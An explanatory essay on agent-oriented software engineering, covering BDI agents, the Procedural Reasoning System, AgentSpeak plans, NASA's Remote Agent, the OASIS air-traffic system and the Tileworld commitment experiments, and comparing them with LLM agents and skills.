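# What agent-oriented software engineering learned, and what builders of LLM agents are relearning

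## What agent-oriented software engineering was, and what an LLM agent is

Agent-oriented software engineering is a branch of computer science that treats a large program as a group of agents. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals, without step-by-step instruction. From the late 1980s to the 2010s, researchers built languages for writing agents, platforms for running them, standards for the messages between them, and methods for designing systems of agents. Since 2023, engineers have been building agents around large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and have run into many of the problems that researchers in the older field worked on for decades.

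### What counts as an agent

The field usually defines an agent by four properties. In *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2025) pairs each with what a programmer then has to supply. An agent is situated in an environment, so it needs actions and percepts (the readings it takes in). It is reactive, meaning it responds to changes, so it needs events. It is proactive, meaning it pursues ends on its own initiative, so it needs goals, which Winikoff marks as the key concept. It is social, so it needs messages, protocols and commitments between it and others. Many authors add autonomy. Wooldridge and Ciancarini list it first in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* and define it as acting on one's own internal state without intervention from a person or another program.

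Each property is easy to achieve on its own. Any C function is goal-directed in a sense, since its author wrote it to bring about a result. A lookup table that matches inputs to responses is reactive. But the function's author assumes that nothing relevant will change while it runs, and the table doesn't pursue any goal over time. Wooldridge and Ciancarini thought the hard part was balancing both behaviours in one program, and considered the problem essentially unsolved. They compared it to the way some managers stay with a project long after it is doomed, while others move between projects without finishing any.

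Programmers who already worked with objects, the standard building blocks of languages such as Java, often asked what was new about agents. The difference was control, which the field summed up in the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it because they want to." An object's public method runs when another object calls it, but when one agent asks another to do something, the second agent's own code determines whether it complies.

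Winikoff illustrates the properties with a spacecraft. Most probes of the 1990s followed detailed, timed sequences of commands that a large team on the ground wrote. On 17 May 1999 NASA handed its Deep Space 1 probe, nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, to a program named Remote Agent and gave it broad goals. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the example of finding the craft's position and firing the ion engine whenever practical. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the engineers' own account by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), explains that operators did not know the exact conditions on board, so they specified which goals to achieve in a given period and left the steps open. A planner turned the goals into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule into commands and tracked their progress, while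 a diagnosis module, Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed.

Remote Agent matches the four properties fairly directly. It could read sensors and fire thrusters, and it made its own plans. When the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, Remote Agent produced a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was drawing. If a fault was too serious, it was designed to stop and wait for help from Earth, which counts as a limited form of social ability.

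The flight also exposed a very ordinary bug, a deadlock. On the second morning the ion engine stayed on when Remote Agent should have shut it down, because two threads of the executive were each waiting for the other. The deadlock had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The team halted the experiment, put together a new six-hour scenario and flew it on 21 May, which completed the test objectives. Halting was easy because a separate piece of flight software carried every message between Remote Agent and the spacecraft, and could cut the agent off and stop it. Nayak and colleagues thought this tight control was important in persuading the mission's managers that they could recover the spacecraft.

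### From a theory of intention to a research field

The field took its central idea from philosophy, specifically Bratman's (1987) planning theory of intention. Bratman asked why people form intentions when they could simply act at each moment on whatever they most want. His answer was that an intention settles the question of what to do. Someone who intends to do something tends to keep that intention without reconsidering it, and reasons from it to the next step. The resulting plans are partial, and the person fills them in as circumstances become clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists the benefits: people can act sensibly when there is no time to think, pursue long projects that depend on their future selves, and coordinate with others.

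It also sets out an objection. Suppose that sticking to plans pays off in general, but that on this occasion fresh thought would favour giving the plan up. If the general benefit is a reason to carry on, then making a foolish decision can be enough to justify acting on it. If it is not a reason, Bratman seems to recommend a habit that is irrational exactly when it matters. Bratman later revised the theory to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still dispute whether he succeeded. The objection has less force for an engineer, because a machine with limited time needs a policy that works well on average, and experiments can measure that.

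A year later, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) took the step to engineering. It began from the fact that deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent spends on a choice, the more likely it is that the facts behind the choice have changed. Existing plans can reduce the work. An agent that has planned to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that would make it miss the meeting. In the paper's design, a quick filter discards options that clash with current plans before the slower weighing of options begins, and an override readmits a clashing option if it meets conditions that the designer has marked as important. If the override is too sensitive, the agent rethinks everything at each surprise, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses things it should react to. The design also separates the recipes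 an agent knows, which are stored in a plan library, from the plans it has adopted, which are its intentions, though both are usually called "plans".

The Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989 and published a technical report on it in 1990. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993), the journal article that followed, presented the idea as a specialised form of object-oriented programming. An agent is an object whose state consists of beliefs, capabilities and commitments rather than arbitrary data, and whose messages come in defined types such as informing, requesting and offering. Each agent repeats two steps. It reads its messages and updates its beliefs and commitments according to rules the programmer has written, then carries out any commitments that are due.

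Researchers began to organise around these ideas in the mid-1990s. A workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages (ATAL) first met in 1994, followed by the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems in 1995 and the Autonomous Agents conference in 1997. The three merged in 2002 into the Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems conference (AAMAS), which still runs. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), started in 1996. Methodologies, or documented processes for analysing and designing an agent system, multiplied around 2000, and Gaia and Prometheus became two of the best known.

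Industry adopted little of this, and work on the platforms and methods declined during the 2010s. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that people often considered the pre-LLM field niche or "exotic".

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The dominant design of the period was belief-desire-intention, or BDI, in which an agent keeps explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, defines these psychological-sounding terms in computing terms. A belief is a possibly mistaken record of the state of the world, and can be as simple as the value of a variable or a database entry. The agent needs such records because it sees only part of its world at a time and has to remember the rest.

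A goal is a record of an end state that the agent is meant to bring about. Conventional software mostly keeps no record of why a subroutine is running, so when the subroutine fails, the program cannot look for another way to reach the same end unless the programmer foresaw the failure. In Georgeff's example, a traveller who misses a train can recover because they know where they are and remember where they were going.

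In a BDI system, plans are recipes in a library that the programmer wrote in advance. Remote Agent, by contrast, composed its plans on board. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has adopted and will keep until a stated condition is met. It may be implemented as just a thread of execution that new information can interrupt.

Winikoff gives a small example of how the parts work together. An agent has the goal of getting home and a few plans for doing so: walk if it is dry, catch the bus if it is raining, or cycle if there is a bicycle. It is raining, so the agent walks to the station to catch the bus, but finds that none is due soon. The bus plan fails, but the agent keeps its goal. The rain has now stopped, so the plan to walk applies, and the agent can use it without anyone having written a rule for a late bus followed by dry weather.

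Shoham accepted that anything can be described in mental terms, even a light switch that transmits current whenever it "believes" someone wants it to. That description is coherent but useless, because everybody already understands the switch. For Shoham, agenthood was "in the mind of the programmer", who chooses to analyse and control a component in this way. But he set conditions on using a word like "belief" for part of a machine: there must be a precise theory of belief, the component must be shown to obey it, and the theory must be of real use in analysis or design.

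### Two meanings of "commitment"

The older literature uses "commitment" in two senses. The first is an agent's persistence in its own intention. A commitment strategy is the rule that determines when the agent keeps, reconsiders or drops an intention. The second sense, called a social commitment, is an obligation that one agent owes to another. Both parties can inspect a social commitment, whereas an intention is private.

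Shoham's article illustrates the difference with a story about a car factory. Calvin, a welding robot, promises Alfred that it will weld ten car bodies that day. When six are left, Brenda asks Calvin to commit to four urgent cars of hers. Calvin declines because the two commitments conflict. Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin, but Alfred refuses. She then goes to the plant's coordinating program, Dashiel, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows.

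If Calvin had decided only for itself to weld ten bodies, it could have changed the decision without asking anyone. Shoham defined a decision as an obligation to oneself, so the same notation covers decisions and obligations to others. They differ in who may cancel them. An agent may cancel what it owes itself and what others owe it, but an obligation to someone else lasts until that party releases the agent or the agent finds that it can no longer deliver.

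### LLM agents

An LLM agent is an agent in which a large language model chooses the next action. A program calls the model in a loop and gives it tools. The model takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text. The runtime, which builders also call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model, and it handles nearly everything else.

On each pass through the loop, the runtime assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that searches the web, edits a file or runs code. The runtime checks the request against any limits the builders have set, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the runtime reaches a limit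 on time, cost or number of steps.

The prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Long jobs exceed this limit, so builders add memory, which is storage outside the model. The runtime fetches material from memory back into the prompt when it seems relevant. Builders also use subagents, where the main agent hands part of a job to a second loop with its own context window and gets back only the result. Among the frameworks that Bădică and colleagues survey, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev assign each agent a role through a written profile, while Letta (formerly MemGPT) arranges memory in tiers.

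An LLM agent runs a loop like Shoham's, in which messages come in, the agent's state changes, and actions go out. The main change is in the first of his two steps, where a model with billions of learned parameters has replaced the programmer's rules. The runtime has a precedent in the software that stood between Remote Agent and the spacecraft.

That replacement complicates each of the BDI notions. When a programmer tells a conventional knowledge base a new fact, the fact goes into a record that anyone can inspect and correct. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with telling an LLM that Google has a new chief executive. The sentence affects the model's answers while it remains in the prompt, but the next user gets no benefit from it, because the model's underlying knowledge has not changed. A memory store helps only by putting the sentence back in the prompt, and the model may not give it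 due weight. In a bare LLM agent, the goal is also text in the prompt, and so is the to-do list, if there is one. No explicit condition determines when the agent may drop an item unless the builders write one into the runtime. By Shoham's test, calling that list an "intention" would require showing that the agent treats it as one.

Builders gain a great deal in exchange, because an LLM agent can attempt a task nobody wrote a recipe for, while a BDI agent can do only what its recipes cover. Winikoff's talk lists weak planning among the faults of LLMs, but its evidence is a September 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which is too old to show whether the models of late 2026 plan badly. The talk also lists opacity, which is a more lasting difference between LLMs and a library of written plans.

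Bădică and colleagues, who come from the older field, regard "agentic AI" as largely a new label for an established subject, and warn that its builders risk redoing work the field has already done. Winikoff, from the same field, asks how the old concepts could make LLM-based systems more reliable and transparent. These researchers have an obvious stake in their field's relevance. Much of what the field learned also rests on the assumption that a programmer wrote the agent's goals and plans in a form other people could read, so it is an open question which lessons still apply when a language model makes the decisions.

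## How the Procedural Reasoning System chose among written plans

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was one of the first working BDI systems, and many later agent languages borrowed from it. A team at SRI International, a research institute in California, built it in the 1980s. An agent running PRS picked a procedure from its plan library that suited its goal and the current situation, and could switch to another if that one failed.

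### Why the plans came ready-made

Most planning programs of the time had one part that worked out a complete sequence of basic actions and another that carried it out. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) explained why this design was badly suited to a robot in a changing world. The search for a plan could take exponentially long, and the robot did nothing until it finished. The robot would also learn much of what it needed to know only while acting, just as someone driving to the airport finds out on the way which lane to take and when to slow down. These programs could repair a plan for a fixed goal, but they could not set the goal aside for a more urgent one.

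Georgeff and Lansky also pointed out that people learn many plans by being told or trained, rather than by working them out from first principles. PRS therefore stored whole procedures, which its builders called "knowledge areas" and later writers called plans. Most steps in a procedure were goals rather than basic actions, so the agent could put off deciding how to achieve each goal until it reached that step.

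SRI tested the system on a mobile robot named Flakey, acting as an astronaut's assistant on an imaginary space station. The robot planned a route to another room, steered out of its own room and along the corridors, and avoided obstacles. When someone at a keyboard simulated a fault in one of the station's jets, the robot interrupted its trip to diagnose it.

### What a plan looks like

PRS represented procedures as graphs. AgentSpeak(L), a language that Anand Rao published in 1996, reduced the idea to a line or two of text. This plan, from Winikoff's talk, is for an agent that has to deliver coloured blocks in a set order:

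```
+!deliver : colour(B,C) & nextColour(C) & ~holding(B)
    <- gotoBlock(B); pickUp; !deliver.
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means something new and the exclamation mark means a goal to achieve, so this plan becomes relevant when the agent acquires the goal `deliver`. A new belief can also trigger a plan, which is how an agent reacts to events unrelated to its current goals.

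The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, must be true according to the agent's beliefs. Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) fills in by searching those beliefs. Here it looks for a block B that the agent is not holding and whose colour C is the next one required.

The plan's body comes after the arrow. In it, the agent goes to the block, picks it up and then takes on `deliver` again as a subgoal. The interpreter chooses a plan afresh for that subgoal, based on what the agent believes at that point.

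### One pass through the interpreter

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out the general loop behind PRS and its successor dMARS, the Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System. In AgentSpeak(L)'s terms, each pass goes like this:

1. An event arrives. It may be a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs.
2. The interpreter finds the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event.
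3. It tests their context conditions. The plans that pass are the applicable ones.
4. It selects one applicable plan and adopts it as an intention.
5. It runs one step of one intention. The step may be an action in the world, or a subgoal that becomes a new event.

The interpreter then collects outside events, drops goals and intentions that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts again. Researchers later used a simulated world called Tileworld to test how readily an agent should give up an intention.

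An intention is a stack of unfinished plans. When a step posts a subgoal, the plan for that subgoal goes on top, just as an ordinary program keeps track of nested subroutines. An agent can have several stacks at once, some running and others waiting for a condition such as a drop in pressure. The interpreter checks for new events after each step, so it can respond to an emergency partway through a long plan.

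Rao and Georgeff had also developed a logical theory of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they admitted that no program could implement it literally, because the proofs it required were not computable. The practical systems gave up some of the logic for speed. They stored only simple facts about the present, without "either this or that" or "if this, then that" statements, and relied on the written plans for knowledge of how to achieve goals.

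### The failed bus plan

The agent going home in the rain shows what the interpreter does when a plan fails. Written in AgentSpeak style, Winikoff's four plans are:

```
+!go(home)       : ~raining      <- walk(home).
+!go(home)       : raining       <- !catchBus(home).
+!go(home)       : have(bicycle) <- cycle(home).
+!catchBus(home) : true          <- walk(station); checkBusSoon;
                                    wait; boardBus.
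```

The agent acquires the goal `go(home)`, and the three plans with that trigger become relevant. Because it is raining, the walking plan is not applicable. The bus plan is applicable, and so is the cycling plan if the agent has a bicycle. If the interpreter selects the bus plan, that plan's only step posts the subgoal `catchBus(home)`. The interpreter then pushes the only plan for that subgoal onto the stack. Over the next few passes, the agent walks to the station and checks for a bus.

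No bus is due soon, so the check fails, and the plan containing it fails too. The library has no other plan for `catchBus(home)`, so that subgoal fails, and so does the bus plan that posted it. The goal `go(home)` is still in place, so the interpreter returns to the plans for that goal and tests their conditions against the agent's current beliefs. The rain has since stopped, so the walking plan now applies, and the agent walks home.

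Switching plans does not undo the steps already taken. The agent is now at the station, so it has to walk home from there. In other settings, a half-finished plan might leave a valve open or a resource locked, so the agent may have to clean up before it tries another plan.

When a plan fails, some interpreters automatically try the remaining applicable plans. Jason, the best-known implementation of AgentSpeak, instead treats the failure of a goal as an event, and the programmer writes a plan to handle it.

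### Many behaviours from a few plans

Winikoff describes goals and plans as a compact way to express many behaviours. For example, suppose a job consists of four subgoals in a fixed order, and the library has three plans for each subgoal, plus one plan that lists the subgoals. If every plan works first time, these thirteen plans give the agent 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to do the job.

There are many more ways to complete the job if plans can fail. For a single subgoal, the agent may succeed with its first choice (3 ways), with its second after one failure (3 × 2 = 6 ways), or with its third after two failures (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways). That makes 15 ways per subgoal, so the thirteen plans allow 15⁴ = 50,625 ways to complete the whole job.

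Nesting makes the number grow faster still. If each goal has *p* plans and each plan has *s* subgoals, the number of ways to achieve a goal with *d* levels beneath it, ignoring failures, is

*n*(*d*) = *p* × *n*(*d* − 1)^*s*, with *n*(0) = 1.

If each goal has three plans and each plan has two subgoals, there are 3 ways to achieve a goal with one level of plans, 27 with two levels and 2,187 with three. These are upper limits, because context conditions rule out many combinations. For example, the agent going home can't switch from walking to taking the bus unless the weather changes.

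The programmer never has to list the combinations of plans, and can add a plan for one subgoal without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff gave an example from an air-combat simulator. After its developers replaced the FORTRAN rules that modelled pilots' reasoning with plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. This is the builders' own figure for a single system, but it is consistent with being able to change plans separately. The number of combinations also makes it hard to test every behaviour.

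### The space shuttle's thrusters

The best-known application of PRS was to the shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turned the craft and adjusted its position. Astronauts already had manuals of procedures for faults in these thrusters. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes how Georgeff and Ingrand turned those procedures into plans for two PRS agents. One agent, RCS, held the fault procedures and used only pressures and valve positions. The other, INTERFACE, read the sensors and prompted the astronauts to move switches. Leaving the cross-checks on individual sensors out of RCS kept the fault procedures short and close to the manual.

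Even closing a valve gave INTERFACE more than one intention to manage. A valve took about two seconds to move, and during that time its indicator disagreed with its switch. Because this could also be a sign of a fault, the disagreement triggered a checking plan, which suspended itself until the two agreed or ten seconds had passed. The plan alerted the crew only if the indicator was still wrong. Meanwhile, the original request stayed active as a separate intention.

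When an agent had several active intentions, the order in which it pursued them could determine whether it got the right answer. In one test scenario, a pressure sensor stuck at 170 pounds per square inch while the other sensor on the same tank correctly read 245. The low reading set off an alarm, and RCS asked INTERFACE for the tank's pressure to check whether the alarm was genuine. INTERFACE had to answer the request and find out why its two sensors disagreed. If it answered first, it would average the readings and report 207.

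The developers prevented this with a metalevel plan, a plan for managing the agent's own intentions. They marked certain plans as safety handlers, and the metalevel plan put those ahead of everything else. INTERFACE therefore identified the faulty sensor first and reported 245, so RCS concluded that the alarm was false.

The team ran all of this against a simulator it had built. Georgeff and Ingrand considered the results a severe and positive test, but they wrote that critical research problems remained before the system would be reliable enough for real space operations. According to NASA's magazine *Spinoff* (NASA, 2006), the software first monitored the thrusters of the shuttle Discovery in 1997. The article is mostly about an online dating company that Georgeff advised and describes only monitoring, so it is weak evidence that PRS ever controlled anything in flight.

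### Landing order at Sydney airport

Georgeff later directed the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII), whose staff used PRS to build OASIS, an advisory system for air traffic at Sydney. At busy times a controller called the Flow Director had to put arriving aircraft in order, give each a landing time, and tell pilots to slow down, take a longer path or circle. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a design with one agent per approaching aircraft and a handful of shared agents. The shared agents worked out the landing order, modelled the wind, checked that aircraft would stay far enough apart, coordinated the work and talked to the Flow Director.

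One of the aircraft agents' plans illustrates the PRS format. Its trigger is the aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint. Its context condition looks up the expected arrival time and the largest acceptable error. Its body subtracts the expected time from the actual time and, if the difference exceeds that error, posts the goal of constructing a new flight plan.

Ljungberg and Lucas describe a case with three identical jets and one runway, where landings must be three minutes apart. OASIS gives the second jet a landing time of 01:03, one minute later than it would otherwise arrive, and suggests reducing its descent speed from 300 to 280 knots. The jet then passes a radio beacon a minute late. Its agent detects the delay and cancels the speed reduction, which puts the jet back on schedule to land at 01:03. If the delay had been too long to make up, the agent would have had to request a later landing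 time, and the third jet would have had to land later too.

The Flow Director stayed in charge throughout. OASIS offered a choice of instructions, and the director could ignore them all and issue others.

In 1992 OASIS ran only on simulated traffic, but it could handle a realistic Sydney peak of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. Rao and Georgeff reported that by 1995 it was receiving live radar data in trials run alongside the airport's normal operations, with as many as seventy or eighty agents active at once. An undated project description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, records that the prototype passed operational tests in April 1995 and that AAII expected to release a commercial version, HORIZON, in late 1997. OASIS was therefore a successful trial, but not a system that an airport relied on every day. Rao and Georgeff also list telecommunications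 networks and business processes among the uses of PRS and dMARS.

### Written procedures return as skills

An LLM agent usually writes its own plan during the task, often as a to-do list that it revises. Its builders have nonetheless gone back to writing procedures. A model may have learned how to produce an expense report in general, but someone has to specify how a particular company wants one done.

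Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, is a format for such procedures. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The instruction file begins with a name and a short description. At the start, the runtime puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the prompt. If the model judges that a description fits the task, it reads the full instructions and opens the other files only when it needs them. This saves space in the context window, which can hold many descriptions but not the full instructions for every skill.

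The format looks a lot like a plan library. The instructions correspond to a plan's body, and the description is closer to the trigger than to the context condition. PRS could use a plan only if it was about the current goal and suited the current state of the world. A description mostly deals with the first requirement. The author of a skill can write "use this only if the database is backed up", but unless the runtime checks for a backup, that condition has an effect only if the model follows it.

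Some research systems have added the missing parts. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older families of agent design with LLM systems, one mechanism at a time. Fan and Lan had listed skill control as one of six combinations of mechanisms that LLM agents still lacked, until they found that a system called GraSP already had it. GraSP selects several skills using calibrated estimates, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. It compiles the skills into a typed structure and verifies that structure. If something fails, it makes a limited number of repairs, then plans again or falls back on an ordinary loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

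This is close to the old sequence of choosing a plan, checking it and trying another. Fan and Lan list SkillOps, another research system, among those that build, combine or manage skills. They also examined SCALAR, which learns from experience when to use its skills but has no reliable fallback to explicit planning, so a system may have some of these features without the others.

Fan and Lan concluded that developers of LLM systems often arrived at such mechanisms independently, with no documented influence from the older designs. Their review is reasonable evidence that researchers have rebuilt this part of BDI, although no second person independently checked the classifications. It records which mechanisms a system contains but doesn't rank systems by performance, so it doesn't show how much the rebuilt version helps.

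### Logical conditions and model judgement

A context condition always gives the same result for the same beliefs and is quick to test, so a programmer can work out in advance when a plan will be available. Georgeff and Ingrand could guarantee that PRS would notice any new event within a fixed time. If the metalevel plans were simple enough to analyse, a developer could also prove that the whole application would respond in time.

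The drawback is that a programmer has to build every relevant distinction into the beliefs. A plan that depends on `raining` won't apply in hail unless the programmer accounted for hail.

Exact evaluation doesn't protect against a badly written condition, either. The block-delivery plan shown earlier has a bug. In a run that Winikoff presents, the agent picks up a blue block and, still carrying it, sets off for a second one, which it fails to pick up. The condition `~holding(B)` should have tested whether the agent was holding anything, but it tests only for that particular block, so the interpreter evaluated it correctly and still chose the wrong plan.

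A language model would have no trouble with hail. It can also match a request to a skill whose author never imagined that wording, and nobody has to translate the situation into logical symbols first. But the match is a judgement, so the model may overlook a skill that fits or load one that doesn't, and a change elsewhere in the prompt may alter the result. If two skills have overlapping descriptions, the model picks between them by a rule that nobody has written down, whereas a PRS developer could write a metalevel plan to make that choice.

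The two approaches also differ after the agent has chosen. The PRS interpreter executed the body of a plan, whereas a model reads a skill's instructions and may adapt them or skip a step. This is useful when the step doesn't suit the case, but dangerous when the step was a safety check. If the model decides to run a script inside the skill, the script runs exactly as written.

LLM agents improve on BDI agents most in handling failure. When a BDI agent runs out of applicable plans, its goal fails, whereas an LLM agent can read the error message and propose a fix. However, a BDI agent always returns to its goal after a plan fails. A bare LLM agent has its goal only as text in the prompt, and after a long series of repairs it may be working on something else.

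The better trade-off depends on the job. Logical conditions suited the stuck pressure sensor because the readings were numbers, the procedure was known and the order of the steps mattered. But no one could write a context condition for a request like "make this look like last quarter's report".

### Putting a language model inside the interpreter

Hybrid designs are meant to keep both advantages by having the model suggest plans and ordinary software control what happens to them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes this division in BDI terms. A model may draft a plan, but the plan becomes an intention only after passing a filter, such as a feasibility check or a person's approval. While the plan runs, monitors check that the conditions it depends on still hold, and explicit rules determine when the agent replans.

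Nowaczyk's running example is an agent that looks after the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. One vehicle reports overheating. The model suggests that recent fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery's cells, and it proposes tests. Other components check each proposed tool call against the rules and run a simulation before any call reaches the vehicle. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent may reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step approved in advance. If any check fails, it takes no action and calls a person. The example is hypothetical and he reports no experiment with it, so it shows where the checks would go but not how well they work. Working hybrids do exist, and Fan and Lan class them as carrying over BDI's structure as well as its vocabulary.

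A hybrid of this kind removes much of the need for a large plan library. The interpreter can use a written plan when one applies and otherwise get a new one from the model. It still keeps the goal, tests the conditions and runs the plan one step at a time.

The case for ready-made plans in 1987 was that searching for a plan took too long, and that a planner that knew only basic actions lacked the practical knowledge people pick up from teaching and experience. The BDI researcher Brian Logan argued that faster computers had already weakened the first reason before LLM agents appeared. Language models changed the second, because they learn a great deal of practical knowledge from their training text and can draft a plan in seconds for a situation nobody foresaw. The shuttle application needed more than a hundred hand-written procedures for one subsystem, and a builder today would not have to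 write a library like that just to get an agent to act sensibly.

Some procedures are still worth writing down, either because a model can't know an organisation's private way of doing things unless someone tells it, or because people need to know beforehand exactly which steps the agent will take. The shuttle's fault procedures were worth writing for the second reason. Astronauts with a leaking fuel line would have had little time to judge whether a newly invented sequence of valve closures was safe.

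## What the Tileworld experiments showed about keeping and dropping goals

An interpreter like the one in PRS drops an intention once the agent has achieved it or can no longer achieve it. But the agent has to check whether either is true, and checking takes time. An agent that reconsiders its goals after every step gets little done, while one that never reconsiders may keep working towards something impossible or pointless. In the 1990s, researchers measured this trade-off in a simulated world called Tileworld. Since 2025, researchers have found LLM agents making both kinds of mistake.

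### A closed door

*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot named Milou. The robot works in a food factory and has to collect a potato crisp from each of two rooms, A and B, and take both to a lab. It sets out for room A, which is slightly nearer, and finds the main door closed. There is another door, but the way to it is a narrow corridor full of boxes.

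The robot's navigation software constantly rates how well the current route suits the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating drops to 0 at the closed door, and the route through the corridor scores only 0.2, so the robot reconsiders and goes to room B first. When it comes back, the door to A is still closed and the rating drops again. This time it has no other errand, so it keeps its intention and makes its way through the boxes.

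Reconsidering helped the first time but changed nothing the second time. Parsons and colleagues' ideal agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. A real agent can only approximate this, because it can't know the result of deliberating before it starts.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the best-known definition of commitment in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They defined a persistent goal, for an agent *x* and a state of affairs *p*, roughly as follows:

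```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =  GOAL(x, LATER p)
              ∧  BEL(x, ¬p)
              ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),
                         ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

BEL stands for what the agent believes and GOAL for what it has chosen to pursue. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "always". LATER *p* means *p* is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means *b* can't happen until *a* has happened.

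The agent wants *p* to become true and believes it isn't true yet. It will not give up the goal until it believes that *p* has come true or never will.

Cohen and Levesque considered an agent like this fanatical, since it would pursue a goal long after the reason for it had disappeared. They therefore defined a second version in which the goal depends on a further condition *q*, and the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. If Milou is fetching crisps because the lab wants to test them, it can stop when it learns that the lab has cancelled the test.

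Rao and Georgeff described three commitment strategies in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so Milou would keep trying to reach room A even after someone had bricked up both doors. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent drops the intention if it believes it has succeeded or if it no longer has the goal behind the intention.

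These conditions refer to the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished may stop, and one that fails to notice its goal is impossible will carry on. The definitions also don't specify how often the agent should check, and the Tileworld experiments tested this.

### Bold and cautious agents

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990. In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished.

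The experiments measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved, which allowed comparison between easy and hard worlds. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and how long the agent took to form a plan. Holes continued to appear and disappear while the agent planned.

Their agents differed in how much of a plan they carried out before reconsidering. A bold agent finished the whole plan, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and a normal agent reconsidered after a fixed number of steps in between.

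Every agent became less effective as the world changed faster. When planning took a long time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one, which spent much of its time making plans and used only the first step of each. The cautious agent did better when planning took little time and the world changed quickly, because it soon noticed that a hole had vanished or that a closer one had opened. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent improved if it reconsidered when its target vanished or a nearer hole appeared.

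In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. Besides filling holes, the agent had to keep itself fueled and could build stockpiles of tiles, so it had more to deliberate about. Pollack used the filter and override she had designed with Bratman and Israel, and tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

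The most committed agent generally did better than the least committed one, but how much better depended on how fast the world changed. In a slow world, the agent had few new options and plenty of time to consider them, so filtering them helped little. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank again because each missed opportunity mattered more. At the slowest and fastest settings, the difference was not statistically significant. Increasing commitment past a certain level made no difference.

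Commitment never did significant harm in Pollack's experiment, but in Kinny and Georgeff's, the cautious agent sometimes beat the bold one. The difference may be partly due to the override in Pollack's experiment, which let even a highly committed agent respond to something important.

### Choosing when to reconsider

In these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* let the agent choose it while running. They treated deliberation as an action whose value is the improvement it is likely to bring minus the loss from the time it takes. The agent deliberates if this value is higher than that of the next step of its current plan.

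Calculating this exactly would take too long, so their Tileworld agent used a rough rule. It carried on towards its current hole if

distance to the current hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ expected number of new holes since it last deliberated.

If the average distance is 8 steps and two new holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 4 steps. An agent 3 steps from its hole keeps going, while one 6 steps away stops to reconsider, because there is a good chance one of the new holes is closer.

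Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with bold and cautious ones on a 20-by-20 grid, in trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When a plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most. The adaptive agent was then only about as effective as the bold one, but it made far fewer moves.

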